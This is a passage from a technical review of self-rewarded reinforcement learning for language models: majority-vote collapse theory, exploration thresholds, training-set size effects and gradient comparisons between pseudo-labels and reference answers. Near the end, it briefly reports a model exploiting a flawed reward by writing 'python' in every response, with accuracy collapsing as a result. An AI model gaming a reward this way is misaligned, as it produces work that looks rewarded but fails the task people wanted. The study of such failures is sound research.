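| 0.4 | −0.048 | +0.24 | −0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0.6 | +0.048 | +0.24 | −0.24 |
| 0.9 | +0.072 | +0.09 | −0.09 |

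The drift under majority voting has three fixed points, where it is zero, at $p = 0$, $1/2$ and $1$. The point at 1/2 is unstable, because any lead for either answer tends to grow. The points at 0 and 1 are stable, because the drift pushes nearby policies toward them. Ding finds the same pattern for every group of three or more responses.

$F$ does not depend on which answer is correct, so a model that starts at $p = 0.6$ moves toward 1 whether A is right or wrong. With reference answers, the drift is $p(1-p)$ if A is correct. This is positive for every $p$ between 0 and 1, so $p$ rises even when it starts low. Voting multiplies this drift by $2p-1$, which is negative when $p$ is below 1/2.

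Training is unlikely to reverse direction near a fixed point. If A has a probability of 0.99, about 97% of groups are unanimous and change nothing. Of the groups that split, 99% favor A and make B even rarer.

Training also slows near certainty. In this model, the probability of the losing answer eventually falls in proportion to 1 divided by the number of steps, which is slower than geometric decline. Each step covers a shrinking fraction of the full update, so the model violates even the stronger condition in He and colleagues' proof, although $p$ still approaches 1. The decline was faster in their four measured runs, perhaps because common optimizers enlarge small gradients.

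### How chance can reverse the order

The drift is an average, and the votes in an actual run vary around it. Hwang and colleagues work out how often this noise lets the runner-up win. Let $\zeta_0$ be the difference between the log-probabilities of the two leading answers at the start, and let $\eta$ be the step size. If each answer has its own adjustable parameter and the steps are small, then

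$$P(\text{runner-up wins}) \approx 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\zeta_0}{\bar\sigma\sqrt{\eta}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $\bar\sigma$ measures the accumulated noise of the votes. Early votes have the most influence because the drift later amplifies any gap they create.

With two answers, three responses and rewards measured relative to the group average, $\bar\sigma$ is 2/3. If the answers start at 55% and 45%, the initially less likely answer wins about 17% of the time with a step size of 0.1 and about 0.1% of the time with a step size of 0.01. Majority stability is therefore a reasonable approximation only when the initial lead is large compared with the noise.

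### Three regimes of exploration

If agreement alone drives a model toward one answer, an opposing force might stop it. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026), by two of the same researchers, studies this possibility. It defines exploration as any term in the reward or training loss that keeps probability spread over many answers.

Their simplest case replaces the majority vote with an agreement reward, which is the probability that another response gives the same answer. It also adds a pull toward the uniform distribution, in which all $n$ answers are equally likely. If $c$ is the strength of that pull, the log-probability score $z_i$ of answer $i$ changes at the rate

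$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = p_i\Big(p_i - \sum_j p_j^2\Big) + c\Big(\frac{1}{n} - p_i\Big)$$

The agreement term raises answers that are more popular than average, and the exploration term raises answers with less than an equal share.

The balance between the terms determines which policies are stable. Near the uniform distribution, a small lead $\delta$ adds $\delta/n$ to the rate through agreement and subtracts $c\delta$ through exploration. The uniform policy is therefore stable only if $c$ exceeds $1/n$. When one answer leads with probability $M$ and the others are equal, the terms cancel if

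$$c = \frac{n}{n-1}\,M(1-M)$$

The right-hand side is largest at $M = 1/2$, where it equals $n/(4(n-1))$. Above this maximum, no policy with a leading answer can last. For ten answers, the two boundaries are 0.1 and about 0.278.

| Exploration strength | Stable policies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Only collapsed ones | At 0.05, the leading answer ends at 95% |
| 0.1 to 0.278 | Both kinds, and the start decides | At 0.2, a leader that starts above 24% ends at 76%, and one that starts lower falls back to 10% |
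| Above 0.278 | Only spread-out ones | Every answer ends at 10% |

The examples with a leading answer assume that the other answers are all equally likely. "Collapsed" has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere. It means only that one answer dominates, and that answer may be correct.

Hwang and Hwang prove that, below the lower boundary, almost every starting policy settles on the answer that was initially most probable. They therefore prove majority stability in this setting rather than assume it, but only because the model follows the average update and leaves out the noise.

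In the middle regime, preventing collapse takes less exploration than undoing it. If the leading answer starts with a probability only slightly above 10%, an exploration strength just over 0.1 is enough to stop it from growing. At 40%, the required strength is about 0.267, and at 50%, only a strength above 0.278 will reduce the leading answer's probability.

A majority vote needs stronger exploration than an agreement reward. With ten answers and 16 responses, Hwang and Hwang calculate boundaries of 0.363 and 0.766 for voting, compared with 0.0875 and 0.243 for agreement measured within the group. These figures assume one leading answer and equally likely rivals. Hwang and Hwang also roughly compare the boundaries with the KL penalty in majority-vote training, whose weight of 0.001 is far below the lower boundary. This is consistent with He and colleagues' runs, in which a light penalty delayed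 collapse only a little. In this theory, raising the sampling temperature changes how fast a policy collapses but not whether it does.

The effect of an exploration bonus also depends on where the algorithm adds it. Consider a bonus for rare answers, equal to $c_b$ times the negative logarithm of an answer's share of the group. If seven of eight responses agree, each majority response earns $1 + c_b\ln(8/7)$ and the dissenting response earns $c_b\ln 8$. The dissenting response earns more if $c_b\ln 7 > 1$, or $c_b$ above 0.514. This threshold applies if the algorithm adds the bonus to the reward before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If the algorithm adds the bonus after the division, Hwang and Hwang calculate that preventing collapse takes a strength of about 1.375, because the division has already enlarged the gap between the rewards from the vote.

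### Why exploration cannot correct a wrong majority

Uniform smoothing and the rare-answer bonus apply the same rule to every answer, so two answers with equal probabilities get equal average updates and stay equal. A minority answer therefore cannot overtake the leader, because their probabilities would first have to become equal and would then stay equal. Hwang and Hwang prove that the average update never changes the ranking of answers by probability, however strong the exploration is.

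Exploration can still keep a correct minority answer available. In the example with ten answers and a strength of 0.2, suppose the leading answer, with a probability of 76%, is wrong. The correct answer keeps about 2.6%, so at least one of 32 responses is right 57% of the time. Without exploration, that chance would fall toward zero. If the strength is above the upper boundary, the correct answer has a probability of 10% and appears in 97% of groups of 32 responses, but the model then guesses uniformly.

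For a minority answer to win, training needs a signal that depends on something other than popularity. A checker that rejects wrong solutions would provide one. The reward in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* could also do so in principle, because it depends on whether a response's intermediate steps already point to its final answer. A less popular answer can then receive a higher reward than the majority answer if its intermediate steps point to it more consistently. The paper reports that correct responses show this pattern more often than incorrect ones, but wrong answers can show it too.

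### A test on MATH-500

Hwang and Hwang tested the rare-answer bonus by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 MATH-500 problems without reference answers. Before training, they had used the reference answers to choose problems so that the model's initial majority answer was wrong on half of them. The model wrote eight responses per problem at each of the 200 training steps.

A problem counted as collapsed when one answer had at least 95% of the responses, and problems already close to that at the start were left out. Without the bonus, 66% to 79% of problems collapsed, depending on the random seed. With a bonus of 0.6 inside the reward, just above the predicted threshold of 0.514, at most 2% did. When the same bonus was added after the division, 62% to 77% still collapsed. The strength needed to prevent collapse there was between 1.2 and 1.8, a range that includes the predicted value of 1.375.

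Preventing collapse did not make the model's typical answer better.

| Measure | Before training | Majority vote | Majority vote with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 0.354 | 0.481 | 0.365 |
| Pass@32 | Not given | 0.561 | 0.710 |
| Accuracy when a separate model picks the best of 32 | 0.603 | 0.526 | 0.569 |

The bonus kept more correct answers among the 32 responses but lost most of the gain in pass@1. The last row shows that the separate model, trained to score reasoning steps, selected correct answers more often from the bonus-trained model's responses than from the ordinary one's, but most often from the untrained model's. In this experiment, when a selector was available, self-rewarded training was worse than no training, even with the exploration bonus.

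The collapse rates are good evidence for the thresholds because the contrast between the two bonus positions appeared in every seed. The accuracy figures are harder to generalize because they come from one small model and a set of problems with unusually many wrong majorities. Ordinary voting did not improve majority accuracy on these problems.

### What a one-problem model leaves out

Answers to a single problem share parameters, although the simplest equations assume they don't. When training pushes down the trailing answers, it also pushes down whichever of the two leading answers shares more parameters with them. Hwang and colleagues found that a formula without this effect fit their multiple-choice runs only if they multiplied the step size by 12 to 40. In some runs with three or more close options, an answer outside the top two won between 31% and 61% of the time, which the two-leader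 formula rules out.

The equations also represent only the final answer of each response. Under Theorem 1, the solutions that lead to the majority answer should stay as varied as in the original model, so the theorem cannot explain why Shafayat and colleagues' collapsed model produced random words in its responses.

The mathematical model's largest omission is how training on one problem affects the others. In one experiment, He and colleagues collected eight responses to each of 1,024 problems, held one vote on each problem, and made 1,024 updates, each on one problem, without refreshing the votes. The majority-vote reward reached 1, which they take as confirmation of the theory. But accuracy on three sets of competition problems fell to zero, although a language model that had kept its first majority answers should have done much better on similar problems. The equal numbers of updates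 and problems also imply one update per problem, so most of the pressure toward agreement on any one problem must have come from updates on the others.

Hwang and Hwang saw this interaction directly when they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 64 multiple-choice questions. Although the questions differed, the model's answers to most of them settled on the same letter, and some switched to another letter after collapsing. Ding's full model therefore gives all the problems a shared parameter, and the drift $F$ is only its starting point.

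## How the number of training problems matters

If training on one problem changes a model's answers to others, the size of the training set should matter. He et al. tested this by drawing random subsets of 32 to 16,384 problems from DAPO-17k and training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each with the majority-vote reward. Every run had 600 steps with 32 problems per step, so the runs differed only in how often the same problems repeated.

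| Problems in the training set | Passes through the set | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 600 | Stable |
| 128 | 150 | Stable |
| 512 | 37.5 | Collapse |
| 2,048 | 9.4 | Collapse |
| 8,192 | 2.3 | Collapse |
| 16,384 | 1.2 | Collapse |

The researchers used three random seeds for the sets of 32, 128 and 512 problems. Training on 32 problems never led to collapse, and training on 512 always did. For this model and these settings, the threshold lies between 128 and 512 problems.

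With 16,384 problems, the model saw most of them only once, so here too the collapse must have come mainly from updates on other problems. With 32 problems, the model saw each one 600 times. The majority-vote reward quickly approached 1, while accuracy on the training problems stayed high. Unanimous votes have no further effect on the model, so it had probably almost stopped changing long before step 600.

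"Stable" refers to average accuracy here. A small set can still cost the model individual problems, as happened in training on AIME 2024.

### Small test sets and large training sets

In another comparison, He and colleagues trained on either the 40 problems of AMC 2023 or all of DAPO-17k, using 40 problems per step in both cases. On the AMC problems, reward and accuracy rose and then leveled off, and the model also improved on AIME 2024, which it had not trained on. On DAPO-17k, accuracy rose and then fell. They conclude that self-rewarded training is best suited to test-time training, in which a model adapts to the unlabeled questions it has to answer.

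This comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of size than the random subsets are, because AMC and DAPO also differ in difficulty. A third experiment trained for one pass through each of four datasets, which ranged from about 8,000 to 56,000 problems. Accuracy fell with the two largest but was still steady or rising with the two smallest. However, at 64 problems per step, one pass takes about 125 steps for the smallest set and 875 for the largest, so the larger sets may have done worse only because training lasted longer.

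A small test set does not guarantee stability either. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, researchers used majority-vote training on five models with six sets of test questions, and measured accuracy at the end of training rather than at the best checkpoint.

| Test set | Questions | Models that improved | Models that got worse or collapsed |
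|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 5 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 3 | 2 |
| AMC | 83 | 5 | 0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions) | 198 | 3 | 2 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 5 | 0 |
| MMLU-Pro, mathematics only | 1,351 | 2 | 3 |

The two models that collapsed on AIME 2025 had started below 1% accuracy, so the set's difficulty evidently mattered more than its size. The losses on GPQA-Diamond were less than a point each. On the MMLU-Pro questions, which have up to ten options, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct fell from 39.5% to 10.9%, about what a model would score by choosing the same letter every time. MMLU-Pro is the largest of the six sets, but the runs on it also had more than five times as many steps as those on MATH-500.

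### Local overfitting

He and colleagues suggest that small training sets lead to local overfitting. A model that fits 32 problems perfectly has learned 32 isolated facts, which takes only small, local changes to its parameters and leaves its general reasoning intact. Fitting thousands of problems requires changes throughout the network, which shift the policy as a whole.

Their evidence is the KL divergence from the original model. After 600 steps it was 0.057 for the run with 32 problems and about twice that for the run with 512. (These are presumably averages per token. If 0.057 covered whole responses, the answers that became unanimous must already have had about 94% of the votes on average.)

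This measurement does not really test the hypothesis. The researchers computed the divergence on each run's own training problems, so it does not show how much the model changed on other problems and cannot distinguish a local change from a general one. A factor of two is also a modest difference between a stable run and a collapsed one.

The hypothesis has two further difficulties. First, training on small sets improved accuracy on problems outside the set, even when nearly all the initial majority votes in the set were wrong. Learning isolated facts should not have this effect. Second, it is unclear why a general shift should be harmful, since training on the reference answers to DAPO-17k presumably also changes the whole policy, and it improves accuracy.

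### A push that all problems share

Ding explains why a general shift would lead toward a single answer. In the simplest version of the theory, each problem has two possible answers, + and −. The log-odds of + on problem $i$ are

$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v$$

The parameter $u_i$ affects only problem $i$, while $v$ affects every problem. Changing $v$ pushes the answers to many problems the same way, so $v$ represents a shared direction. In a language model, this might be a preference for a certain number or a tendency to format answers a certain way. The coupling $\lambda$ measures how strongly the answers depend on $v$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, an update on one problem moves the log-odds of every other problem by about $\lambda^2$, or 1%, as much as it moves the log-odds of that problem. But 500 such updates in the same direction together move a problem's log-odds five times as much as its own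 update does.

Each training step uses a batch drawn from the $N$ problems. The more problems there are, the less often a given one comes up, so $u_i$ changes at a rate proportional to $1/N$. The shared parameter changes at every step. If $F(z) = p(1-p)(2p-1)$ is the drift from the one-problem model and $\eta$ is the step size, the average change is

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle$$

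where $\langle F\rangle$ is the average drift over all the problems. The term with $1/N$ is the problem's own sharpening, and the term with $\lambda^2$ is the shared push.

Now suppose that half the problems favor + and half favor −, all with a probability of 62% for the favored answer. Their drifts cancel, so there is no shared push. But training samples responses at random, and chance will soon shift all the log-odds slightly one way. A shift of 0.1 toward + makes the favored answer more likely on the problems that favor +, which raises their drift from 0.058 to 0.067. It makes the favored answer less likely on the others, which lowers their drift to 0.047. The drifts no longer cancel, and the difference pushes every problem further toward +.

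This feedback lasts only while the model is uncertain about the problems. Once the favored answers have more than 79% of the probability, the drift weakens as confidence increases, and a small shared shift shrinks instead of growing.

### The critical number of problems

Whether training collapses depends on a race. The shared shift has to become large enough to change answers before the problems settle on the answers they already favor. Let $a$ be the log-odds of the favored answer and $w$ the size of the shared shift. While $w$ is small,

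$$\frac{da}{dt} = \frac{\eta}{N}F(a), \qquad \frac{dw}{dt} = \eta\lambda^2 F'(a)\,w$$

Here $F'(a)$ is the slope of the drift. Adding problems slows the growth of $a$ but not that of $w$. Dividing one equation by the other removes time:

$$\frac{d\ln w}{da} = \lambda^2 N\,\frac{F'(a)}{F(a)}$$

The shift grows from the start of training, when $a = a_0$, until $a$ reaches $z^* = \ln(2+\sqrt{3}) \approx 1.32$, which corresponds to a probability of 79%. Over that period, $\ln w$ increases by

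$$\Lambda = \lambda^2 N \ln\frac{F(z^*)}{F(a_0)}$$

Collapse occurs if this growth makes an initially tiny shift about as large as $a$, because the problems that favored the other answer then change sides. In Ding's simulations, the tipping point was at $\Lambda \approx 2.6$, which means that the shift grew about 13-fold. The critical number of problems is therefore

$$N_c \approx \frac{2.6}{\lambda^2 \ln\big(F(z^*)/F(a_0)\big)}$$

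When $a_0 = 0.5$, which corresponds to an initial confidence of 62%, the drift starts at 0.0576 and peaks at 0.0962. The logarithm of the ratio of the peak to the starting value is 0.514. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the critical number of problems is $2.6/(0.01 \times 0.514)$, or about 506. In simulations with these settings, half the runs collapsed at about 536 problems.

The close match is not an independent prediction, because the constant 2.6 comes from the same set of simulations. A better test is whether one constant works across very different settings:

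| Coupling $\lambda$ | Initial probability of the favored answer | $N_c$ from the formula | $N_c$ in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54% | 158 | 189 |
| 0.1 | 62% | 506 | 536 |
| 0.1 | 75% | 10,100 | 8,740 |
| 0.035 | 62% | 4,130 | 5,750 |
| 0.28 | 62% | 65 | 60 |

The formula is never off by more than about 30%, even though the critical number varies by a factor of more than 100. Above 79% initial confidence, the theory predicts no collapse for any number of problems. In simulations that started above this level, the answer did not change on any problem, even when training lasted ten times as long.

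The critical number of 506 is only coincidentally close to the 512 problems at which He and colleagues saw collapse, because Ding chose the coupling and confidence values for the simulations and did not measure them in a language model.

The threshold also depends on how the model is trained. Increasing the batch from 8 to 128 problems raised it only from 355 to 765. With Adam, a common optimizer for language models, it was about nine times as high as with plain gradient descent. Increasing the number of responses per problem from 3 to 16 under GRPO raised it from 548 to 1,557. Although more responses made Qwen3-1.7B-Base collapse sooner on DAPO-17k, voting over more responses could both raise the threshold and speed up collapse when the training set is far larger than the threshold.

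Learning to be more confident on one problem may also make a model more confident in whichever answers it favors on others, so its answers to all of them settle sooner. In the example above, this protective coupling would remove the threshold if it were about a fifth as strong as the shared coupling. The model would then keep its favored answers, including the wrong ones, no matter how many problems it trained on.

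### Tests on a small Transformer

Ding tested the theory on a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. The task was to determine whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. Ding trained the network briefly on correct answers, then on the majority vote among three of its own responses to each problem. Collapse became more common as the training set grew. One version of the network collapsed in none of six runs with 16 problems and in all six with 512 or more.

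To remove the shared direction, Ding ran the network twice on each problem, the second time with the two groups of digits swapped, and subtracted one output $h$ from the other:

$$z(x) = h(x) - h(\bar{x})$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the swapped input. Any change that raises the output equally for all inputs cancels in the subtraction. None of the 168 runs with this design collapsed, even with 2,048 problems. Ding then made such a change possible again by adding an adjustable number, called a bias, to every output. At the weakest of three strengths, 132 of 168 runs collapsed. At the other two combined, 335 of 336 did.

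Restoring the shared direction by adding a bias gives better evidence that it caused the collapse than removing it by subtraction. The subtraction also builds into the network the fact that swapping the groups always reverses the correct answer, and it strengthens the protective coupling. Adding the bias leaves that coupling almost unchanged, so the shared direction very likely caused the collapse.

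The bias was strong, however. Even where it was weakest, an update on one problem affected every other problem nearly a quarter as much as it affected that problem, compared with 1% in the worked example. The experiment shows that a strong shared direction can cause collapse, but not that large language models have one.

The theory was much worse at predicting which networks would collapse. Ding measured the couplings and the initial confidence before training, then used them in simulations to predict whether most runs would collapse for each of 154 combinations of network, settings and training-set size. The predictions were right in 71% of cases, but predicting collapse every time would have been right in 73%.

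The predicted risks were more useful for ranking runs. A randomly chosen run that collapsed had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen stable run about 87% of the time. But the predictions were too low, averaging 46% when 71% of runs collapsed. For one network, the theory implied almost no growth of the shared shift, yet 17 of its 42 runs collapsed.

One reason is that the couplings change during training. In one network, the protective coupling, measured relative to the effect of a problem's own update, fell from 0.42 to 0.07 in a single pass through the data. But the couplings changed much less in the network with the 17 unexpected collapses, and Ding did not establish what went wrong there.

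Ding also tried to prevent collapse with an entropy bonus, a reward for giving + and − equally often across the batch. In the simulations this worked as predicted, and accuracy stayed near 80%. In the Transformer, seven of eight runs collapsed without the bonus, and none of 24 did when its weight was at least 0.5, the threshold from the theory. Accuracy still fell to about 50%, the level of random guessing, because the network gave the two answers about equally often but chose between them by a rule unrelated to the sums.

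According to Ding, a network has several directions that affect many problems at once. Some push one group of problems toward + and another toward −, so the totals stay balanced. When the bonus blocks the direction that favors a single answer, the strongest remaining direction takes over. A researcher who watches only for identical answers across the training set would miss this failure.

### Which explanation fits better

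Both explanations attribute collapse to changes that extend beyond individual problems. Under local overfitting, collapse depends mainly on how far the policy moves as a whole, while under Ding's theory it depends mainly on whether a push shared across problems outpaces the sharpening of individual problems. Several language-model results fit Ding's theory better, although none of the experiments was designed to test it.

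Shafayat and colleagues' two models did not collapse when trained on the easiest third of DAPO, even though that subset has several thousand problems. In Ding's theory, a model that starts out confident on most problems has a much higher threshold for collapse, or possibly no threshold at all.

The shared-direction theory can also explain why training on DAPO was more stable with fixed labels than with refreshed ones. Suppose again that a random shift moves every problem toward +. With fixed labels, the drift on a problem weakens as the model approaches that problem's label. The problems labeled + therefore push less and the problems labeled − push more, which corrects the shift. The same reasoning applies to reference answers. Local overfitting doesn't obviously explain the difference, because fitting thousands of fixed labels should also require changes throughout the network.

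The closest measurement of coupling in a pretrained language model comes from the multiple-choice experiments by Hwang and colleagues. Using measurements made before training, they predicted to within about one percentage point how often the initially leading answer would win in sets of 64 questions. Their predictions of how sharing parameters would change the frequency of each answer letter correlated at 0.97 with the actual changes. Questions that settled early kept pushing the rest toward their own answers.

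Researchers can therefore measure much of the effect of shared parameters in advance, at least for single-letter answers. But the sets were too small to show a threshold like the one He and colleagues found.

Ding did not test the theory on a pretrained language model and calls doing so the most important next step. Ding proposes measuring a small model's couplings and confidence before training, then checking whether they predict the number of problems at which it collapses. A successful prediction would support the theory, but a failed one might only mean that the couplings changed during training, as they did in some of the Transformers.

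Training on small groups of problems would separate the two explanations more directly. A researcher could divide 2,048 problems into 64 groups of 32 and train on each group until the model's votes were nearly unanimous before starting the next. Ding suggests, but has not tested, that small groups would keep training below the critical size. If collapse depends on the overall amount of change, the changes from the 64 groups should add up, and the model should collapse as it does when it trains on all 2,048 problems together. The researcher would need to repeat the experiment with the groups in different orders, because training on one group might bias the results for the next.

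Another test would remove from each update the part that pushes many problems toward the same answer, while letting the model change just as much in other ways. KL divergence on problems outside the training set would show whether the overall change was as large as in an ordinary run. If the model remained accurate, that would mean the direction of the change matters more than its size. If it still collapsed, the researcher would have to check whether another collective direction had replaced the one removed, as in the Transformer with the entropy bonus, before concluding that the theory was wrong.

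## Gradient measurements of when wrong labels cancel out

Self-rewarded training can improve a model even when nearly all its pseudo-labels are wrong. The theory of training on a single problem doesn't explain this, because in that theory a wrong majority answer only becomes more likely. He and colleagues demonstrated the effect in two experiments.

In the first experiment, they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on six MATH500 problems, one at a time. The reward was the average log-probability of a response's tokens. On each of the six problems, the highest-reward response was usually wrong, so training mostly reinforced mistakes. Yet the model's greedy answers to two other problems changed from wrong to right.

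Those two problems were favorable test cases. The model's answers to them had already changed from wrong to right when the researchers trained on them directly, and its highest-reward responses to them were usually right. A general push toward high-probability responses might be enough to correct the answers to such problems. Results on two selected problems cannot show how often training corrects wrong answers to other problems or turns right ones wrong.

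For the second experiment, the researchers chose 32 DAPO problems on which the original model's majority answer was wrong and received more than 40% of 64 votes. They trained the model on these problems with the majority-vote reward. The vote was right on one or two problems in a few early steps, and wrong on all of them after step 100. Accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still rose. On the training problems, wrong answers came to dominate, as the one-problem theory predicts.

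The gains may have little to do with reasoning. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 12,769 problems, using the model's own wrong answers as fixed labels. The model scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than when trained on correct labels, and no better than when rewarded for putting any answer in a box. The experiment with 32 problems didn't include a comparison with this formatting reward, so better formatting could explain its gains too.

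### Comparing two updates on the same responses

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* proposes a more general explanation. Each training step adds up the effects of a batch of problems into one update to the shared parameters. If wrong labels on different problems push the parameters in unrelated directions, their effects mostly cancel.

To test this, the researchers had models write 16 responses to each problem. They computed the gradient of each response's log-probability, which is the direction of parameter change that most rapidly makes the response more likely. A training update is the sum of these gradients, each multiplied by that response's advantage. The researchers could therefore calculate the majority-vote update and the reference-answer update from the same responses by changing only the advantages.

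They compared updates by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones. Even two reference-answer updates differ if they come from different problems, since most of each gradient is specific to its problem. The researchers therefore split the problems into random halves and measured three cosines across the halves:

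- $X$, between a majority-vote update and a reference-answer update
- $Y$, between two reference-answer updates
- $Z$, between two majority-vote updates

The choice of problems adds noise that lowers all three. A standard correction removes it and estimates the cosine between the two average updates:

$$c_\infty = \frac{X}{\sqrt{YZ}}$$

For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, this gives $0.834/\sqrt{0.842 \times 0.831} \approx 0.997$. Sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1, although a true cosine cannot exceed 1. These are the published results for all five models before training:

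| Model | Two reference-answer updates | Majority vote and reference answers | Corrected cosine (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 (0.988–1.006) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 (0.965–1.043) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 (0.968–1.021) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 (0.921–1.072) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 (0.940–1.073) |

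All the intervals include 1, so the two rewards seem to push each model in the same direction on average. But the intervals also include cosines below 1. The lower end of the narrowest interval, 0.988, corresponds to an angle of 9 degrees, and that of the widest, 0.921, to 23 degrees. The measurements rule out a large consistent difference between the rewards, but a smaller one could still matter over hundreds of steps.

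### How much a problem's own label matters

A wrong label has little effect on the model's output on its own problem because the other problems in the batch also change that output. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small step along one problem's gradient changed the model's output on that problem only 1.7 to 1.9 times as much as a step along another problem's gradient did. On the two Qwen3 models, a problem's own gradient accounted for 0.09% to 0.38% of the change in the model's output on that problem in batches of 64 to 128 problems. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, it accounted for 0.83% in a batch of 64.

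These percentages understate the effect because the measure of change grows with the square of the step size. In the researchers' test, a step ten times as large produced about 100 times the measured change. On a linear scale, 0.38% corresponds to about 6% and 0.83% to about 9%, though the other problems still have a larger effect.

In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems. The researchers estimate that the majority-vote update still made right answers more likely on 82% of them. Most of this improvement came from the rest of the batch, which helped almost exactly as much as it would have with reference answers.

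In small batches, a problem's own label matters more. In batches of eight, its share was between 3% and 30% on the researchers' measure. When an update covers only one problem, as in Lin and colleagues' experiments, no other problem offsets a wrong label. This may be another reason He and colleagues saw collapse so early with single-problem updates.

### Shrinkage and misdirection

Replacing the reference answers with a majority vote can change an update's length, its direction or both. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* separates the two effects:

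$$G_{\text{vote}} = (1-\beta)\,G_{\text{ref}} + E_\perp$$

Here $G_{\text{vote}}$ and $G_{\text{ref}}$ are the updates from the vote and from the reference answers. The shrinkage $\beta$ is the fraction of the reference-answer update that is missing from the vote update. The vector $E_\perp$ is perpendicular to $G_{\text{ref}}$, and its length relative to $G_{\text{ref}}$ is the misdirection, $R_\perp$.

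Suppose reference answers give every problem the gradient (1, 0), and on 40% of problems a wrong majority-vote pseudo-label changes this to either (0.5, 1) or (0.5, −1). In a batch of 100 problems, the reference-answer update is (100, 0). If 20 of the wrong labels give (0.5, 1) and 20 give (0.5, −1), the majority-vote update is (80, 0), which is shorter but has the same direction. If all 40 give (0.5, 1), the update is (80, 40), which is about 27 degrees away from the reference-answer update.

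The table covers larger batches. For errors that point up or down at random, it gives the angle for a typical imbalance between the two directions.

| Problems in the batch | Random errors | Errors that all point up |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14° | 27° |
| 100 | 4.5° | 27° |
| 1,000 | 1.4° | 27° |

Real reference-answer gradients are far less alike than in this example. Let $\rho_g$ be the average alignment between the reference-answer gradients of different problems, on the same scale as a cosine, and $\rho_e$ the average alignment between the sideways errors. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the $B$ problems have wrong labels, and $s_e$ and $s_g$ are the typical lengths of the errors and the reference-answer gradients, then

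$$R_\perp = \frac{s_e}{s_g}\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon\,(1-\rho_e+\varepsilon B\rho_e)}{1-\rho_g+B\rho_g}}$$

If the errors have no alignment ($\rho_e = 0$), misdirection approaches zero in large batches, however many labels are wrong. If $\rho_e$ is positive, the errors are coherent, and misdirection never falls below about $\varepsilon\,(s_e/s_g)\sqrt{\rho_e/\rho_g}$.

On Qwen3-4B-Base, the average alignment between reference-answer gradients was 0.022 on problems where the majority answer was right and 0.0066 where it was wrong. For the majority-vote errors, it was 0.0004 and 0.0002, respectively, about what a random reward produced. Even an alignment of 0.0004 would leave a deviation of about 4 degrees in any batch, however large, if half the labels are wrong, $\rho_g$ is 0.02 and the errors are as long as the reference-answer gradients.

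### Problems with no right responses

The main comparison leaves out problems on which all 16 responses are right or all are wrong, because reference answers produce no update on those problems. On Qwen3-4B-Base, this removed 92 of 256 problems. But when all the responses are wrong, majority voting still reinforces the most common answer.

Including these problems hardly changed the corrected cosine, which was 0.985. But the majority-vote update grew from 1.14 to 1.62 times the length of the reference-answer update, and misdirection rose from 0.43 to 0.75. Since $\sqrt{1.62^2 - 0.75^2} \approx 1.44$, the majority-vote update moved the model 1.44 times as far in the reference direction as the reference-answer update did, up from 1.06.

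The extra movement may come from habits that both rewards encourage, such as ending with an answer the program can read. It cannot come from favoring right answers over wrong ones, because the added problems had no right responses. At the first training step, only 67% of the model's responses had a readable answer, and both rewards gave 0 to the rest. The same effect could explain the gains from the 32 problems with wrong majorities. Repeating the comparison with only the readable responses would show how much of the agreement between the rewards concerns correctness.

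### Error rate and error structure

The researchers corrupted reference rewards for Qwen3-1.7B-Base in two ways to separate the effect of the number of errors from the effect of their structure. In one test, they flipped a share of the rewards at random. In the other, they flipped the same share by a single rule, marking the longest correct responses as wrong and the shortest wrong responses as correct. They also tested several rewards that need no reference answers.

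| Reward | Share of rewards that are wrong | Corrected cosine with reference answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 10% | 1.003 |
| | 20% | 1.011 |
| | 31% | 1.036 |
| Flips by the length rule | 10% | 0.773 |
| | 20% | 0.287 |
| | 31% | −0.129 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| Agreement with one randomly chosen response | 19% | 0.961 |
| Self-certainty, adjusted for length | Not applicable | 0.969 |
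| Response length | Not applicable | −0.415 |

The rule-based flips are more informative because they show that the same number of errors can leave the direction intact or reverse it, depending on which responses they affect. The random flips had to preserve the average direction. If each reward flips with probability $\varepsilon$, the expected difference between the rewards for right and wrong responses falls from 1 to $1-2\varepsilon$, so at 30% the average update is 40% as long and points the same way. Individual updates still become much noisier, and at 30% flips, updates from two halves of the problems had a cosine similarity of only 0.27.

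Full training runs mostly support the distinction. *Checking the Checkers* cites an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on MATH-500 after training with rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% after training with correct rewards. In another experiment, a reward that wrongly accepted any response containing the word "python" cut pass@1 on arithmetic tasks from 85.6% to 0.6%, because writing that word earned the reward on every problem.

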